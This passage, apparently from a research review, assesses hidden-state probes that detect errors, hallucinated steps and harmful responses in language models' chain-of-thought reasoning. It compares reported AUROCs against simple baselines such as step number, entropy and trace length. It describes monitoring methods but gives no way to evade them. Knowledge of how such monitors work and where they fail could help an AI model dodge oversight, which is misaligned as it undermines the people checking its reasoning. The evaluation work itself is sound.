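On ProcessBench, the student is worse at finding the first error than a baseline that uses the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities and needs no training on hidden states. The paper's claim that the student outperforms such baselines on familiar data is therefore too broad. The student is nearly perfect on PRM800K when trained on it, but when Alvarez and Baheri trained it only on their other datasets, it found 9.7% of the first errors in PRM800K, with an AUROC of 0.51. Students trained on one model's hidden states also did poorly on another's, with AUROCs between 0.33 and 0.59.

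Part of the student's success could also come from counting steps. The labels treat every step after the first error as wrong, so late steps are labeled wrong more often than early ones. Suppose every solution in a test has ten steps, half the solutions are entirely right, and the first error in the rest is equally likely to be at any step. A detector that used only the step number would have an AUROC of 0.71, close to the student's 0.75 on ProcessBench. The real datasets differ from this example, but Alvarez and Baheri did not test a baseline of this kind, and the length rule shows that such a baseline can be strong.

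*Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) reports the strongest results for single steps in a streaming setting. Its probe scores each sentence as soon as the model has written it. The probe averages the sentence's hidden states, giving later tokens more weight because their hidden states contain more of what the sentence says. On three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, it detected wrong or unsupported sentences with an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.93. Azaria and Mitchell's probe, trained on the same labels, scored 0.82 to 0.91.

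The study's questions came from one dataset that requires combining facts and another that mixes difficult reasoning tasks, so the results provide little evidence about advanced mathematics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labeled the sentences after being told whether the final answer was right. Lu and colleagues then discarded traces whose labels contradicted the final answer or changed implausibly. Experts checked a sample of the remaining labels and agreed with more than 96% of them, but the discarded traces may have been the hardest to judge.

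The probe often missed early errors, which is a problem for a system meant to give early warning. With Llama-3.1-8B and a fixed cutoff of 0.5, it caught about a third of the wrong sentences in the first third of a trace and more than 80% in the last third. But it separated wrong sentences from correct ones better at the start (AUROC 0.89) than near the end (0.82), so a lower cutoff for early sentences might catch more errors.

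Another probe in the study estimates whether the reasoning as a whole has gone wrong, and its score can fall if the model corrects itself. This comes closer to detecting whether a trace is recoverable, although the labels describe the written text and not what the model would do next. At the end of the trace, the probe was right about 78% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B. Since about 73% of that model's answers were wrong, always predicting a wrong answer would have been right almost as often. For an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, which gave wrong answers about half the time, the probe was right 88% of the time.

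Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detection and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models*, also compute a score for every step. They convert the hidden states of several late layers into predictions of the next token and compare these with the model's final prediction:

reasoning score = average of JSD(final prediction, prediction at layer j)

The average covers the step's tokens and the chosen layers. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. The researchers interpret a low score as shallow pattern-matching and a very high one as overthinking. In support, they found lower scores at steps where an irrelevant remark in the problem had misled the model. But the score measures only how much the late layers change the prediction.

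The error detector combines the average score with three other measurements, such as how much the score fluctuates early in the trace. It produces one number for the whole trace, so it does not show where the error is. On mathematics problems, it had an AUROC of 0.80 for a DeepSeek-R1 model with 7 billion parameters and 0.73 for one with 14 billion. Trace length alone had AUROCs of 0.54 and 0.52.

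That is a clear lead over length, but length is a weak baseline. The eleven text features in the Qwen3 study reached 0.77 to 0.78, though on different problems and models. Without a similar classifier tested on these traces, we can't tell how much of the lead depends on the activations. The method also did less well at choosing among several solutions to the same problem. For the 14-billion-parameter model, it ranked a correct solution first in 37% of cases, slightly below the 38% for plain token probability.

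### Mathematical errors and harmful responses

Hidden-state probes have been more successful at other monitoring tasks. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) used the same type of probe to predict harmful responses and mathematical errors in seven reasoning models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The probe read the prompt and the reasoning but not the final response. Its AUROC was 0.82 to 0.97 for harmful responses on the main test, compared with 0.66 to 0.76 for mathematical errors on MATH and 0.31 to 0.76 on GSM8K.

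A score of 0.31 is worse than guessing. Grading explains some of the poor results on GSM8K, because the test marked answers in an unexpected format as wrong and one model often gave such answers. The training may also have contributed. The researchers showed each model solutions from ProcessBench, asked whether they contained an error, and trained the probe on the model's hidden states. As discussed earlier, a probe trained this way may not work on the model's own reasoning, though the same kind of training worked well for harmful responses.

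Chrabąszcz and colleagues then recorded the probe's score after every token and trained a second classifier on the shape of the score curve, using features such as its variability and how often it crossed its average. When they held out one subject area of MATH at a time, this classifier improved on the plain probe in 38 of 49 cases, by 6.3 points of AUROC on average. The gain disappeared for the five Qwen and Llama models when the dataset changed, but two Gemma models did gain on GSM8K, where their plain probes had been the weakest.

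Predictions of harmful responses kept improving as the classifier was given more of the reasoning, but predictions for mathematics were almost as good after the first 5% of the trace as at the end. The researchers conclude that unstable reasoning can be detected almost immediately. It seems at least as likely that the classifier is detecting difficult problems, as Bulut found for a probe that read the first few tokens. In the Qwen3 models, the step after which a trace could not recover typically came 70% to 75% of the way through, long after predictions like these stop improving.
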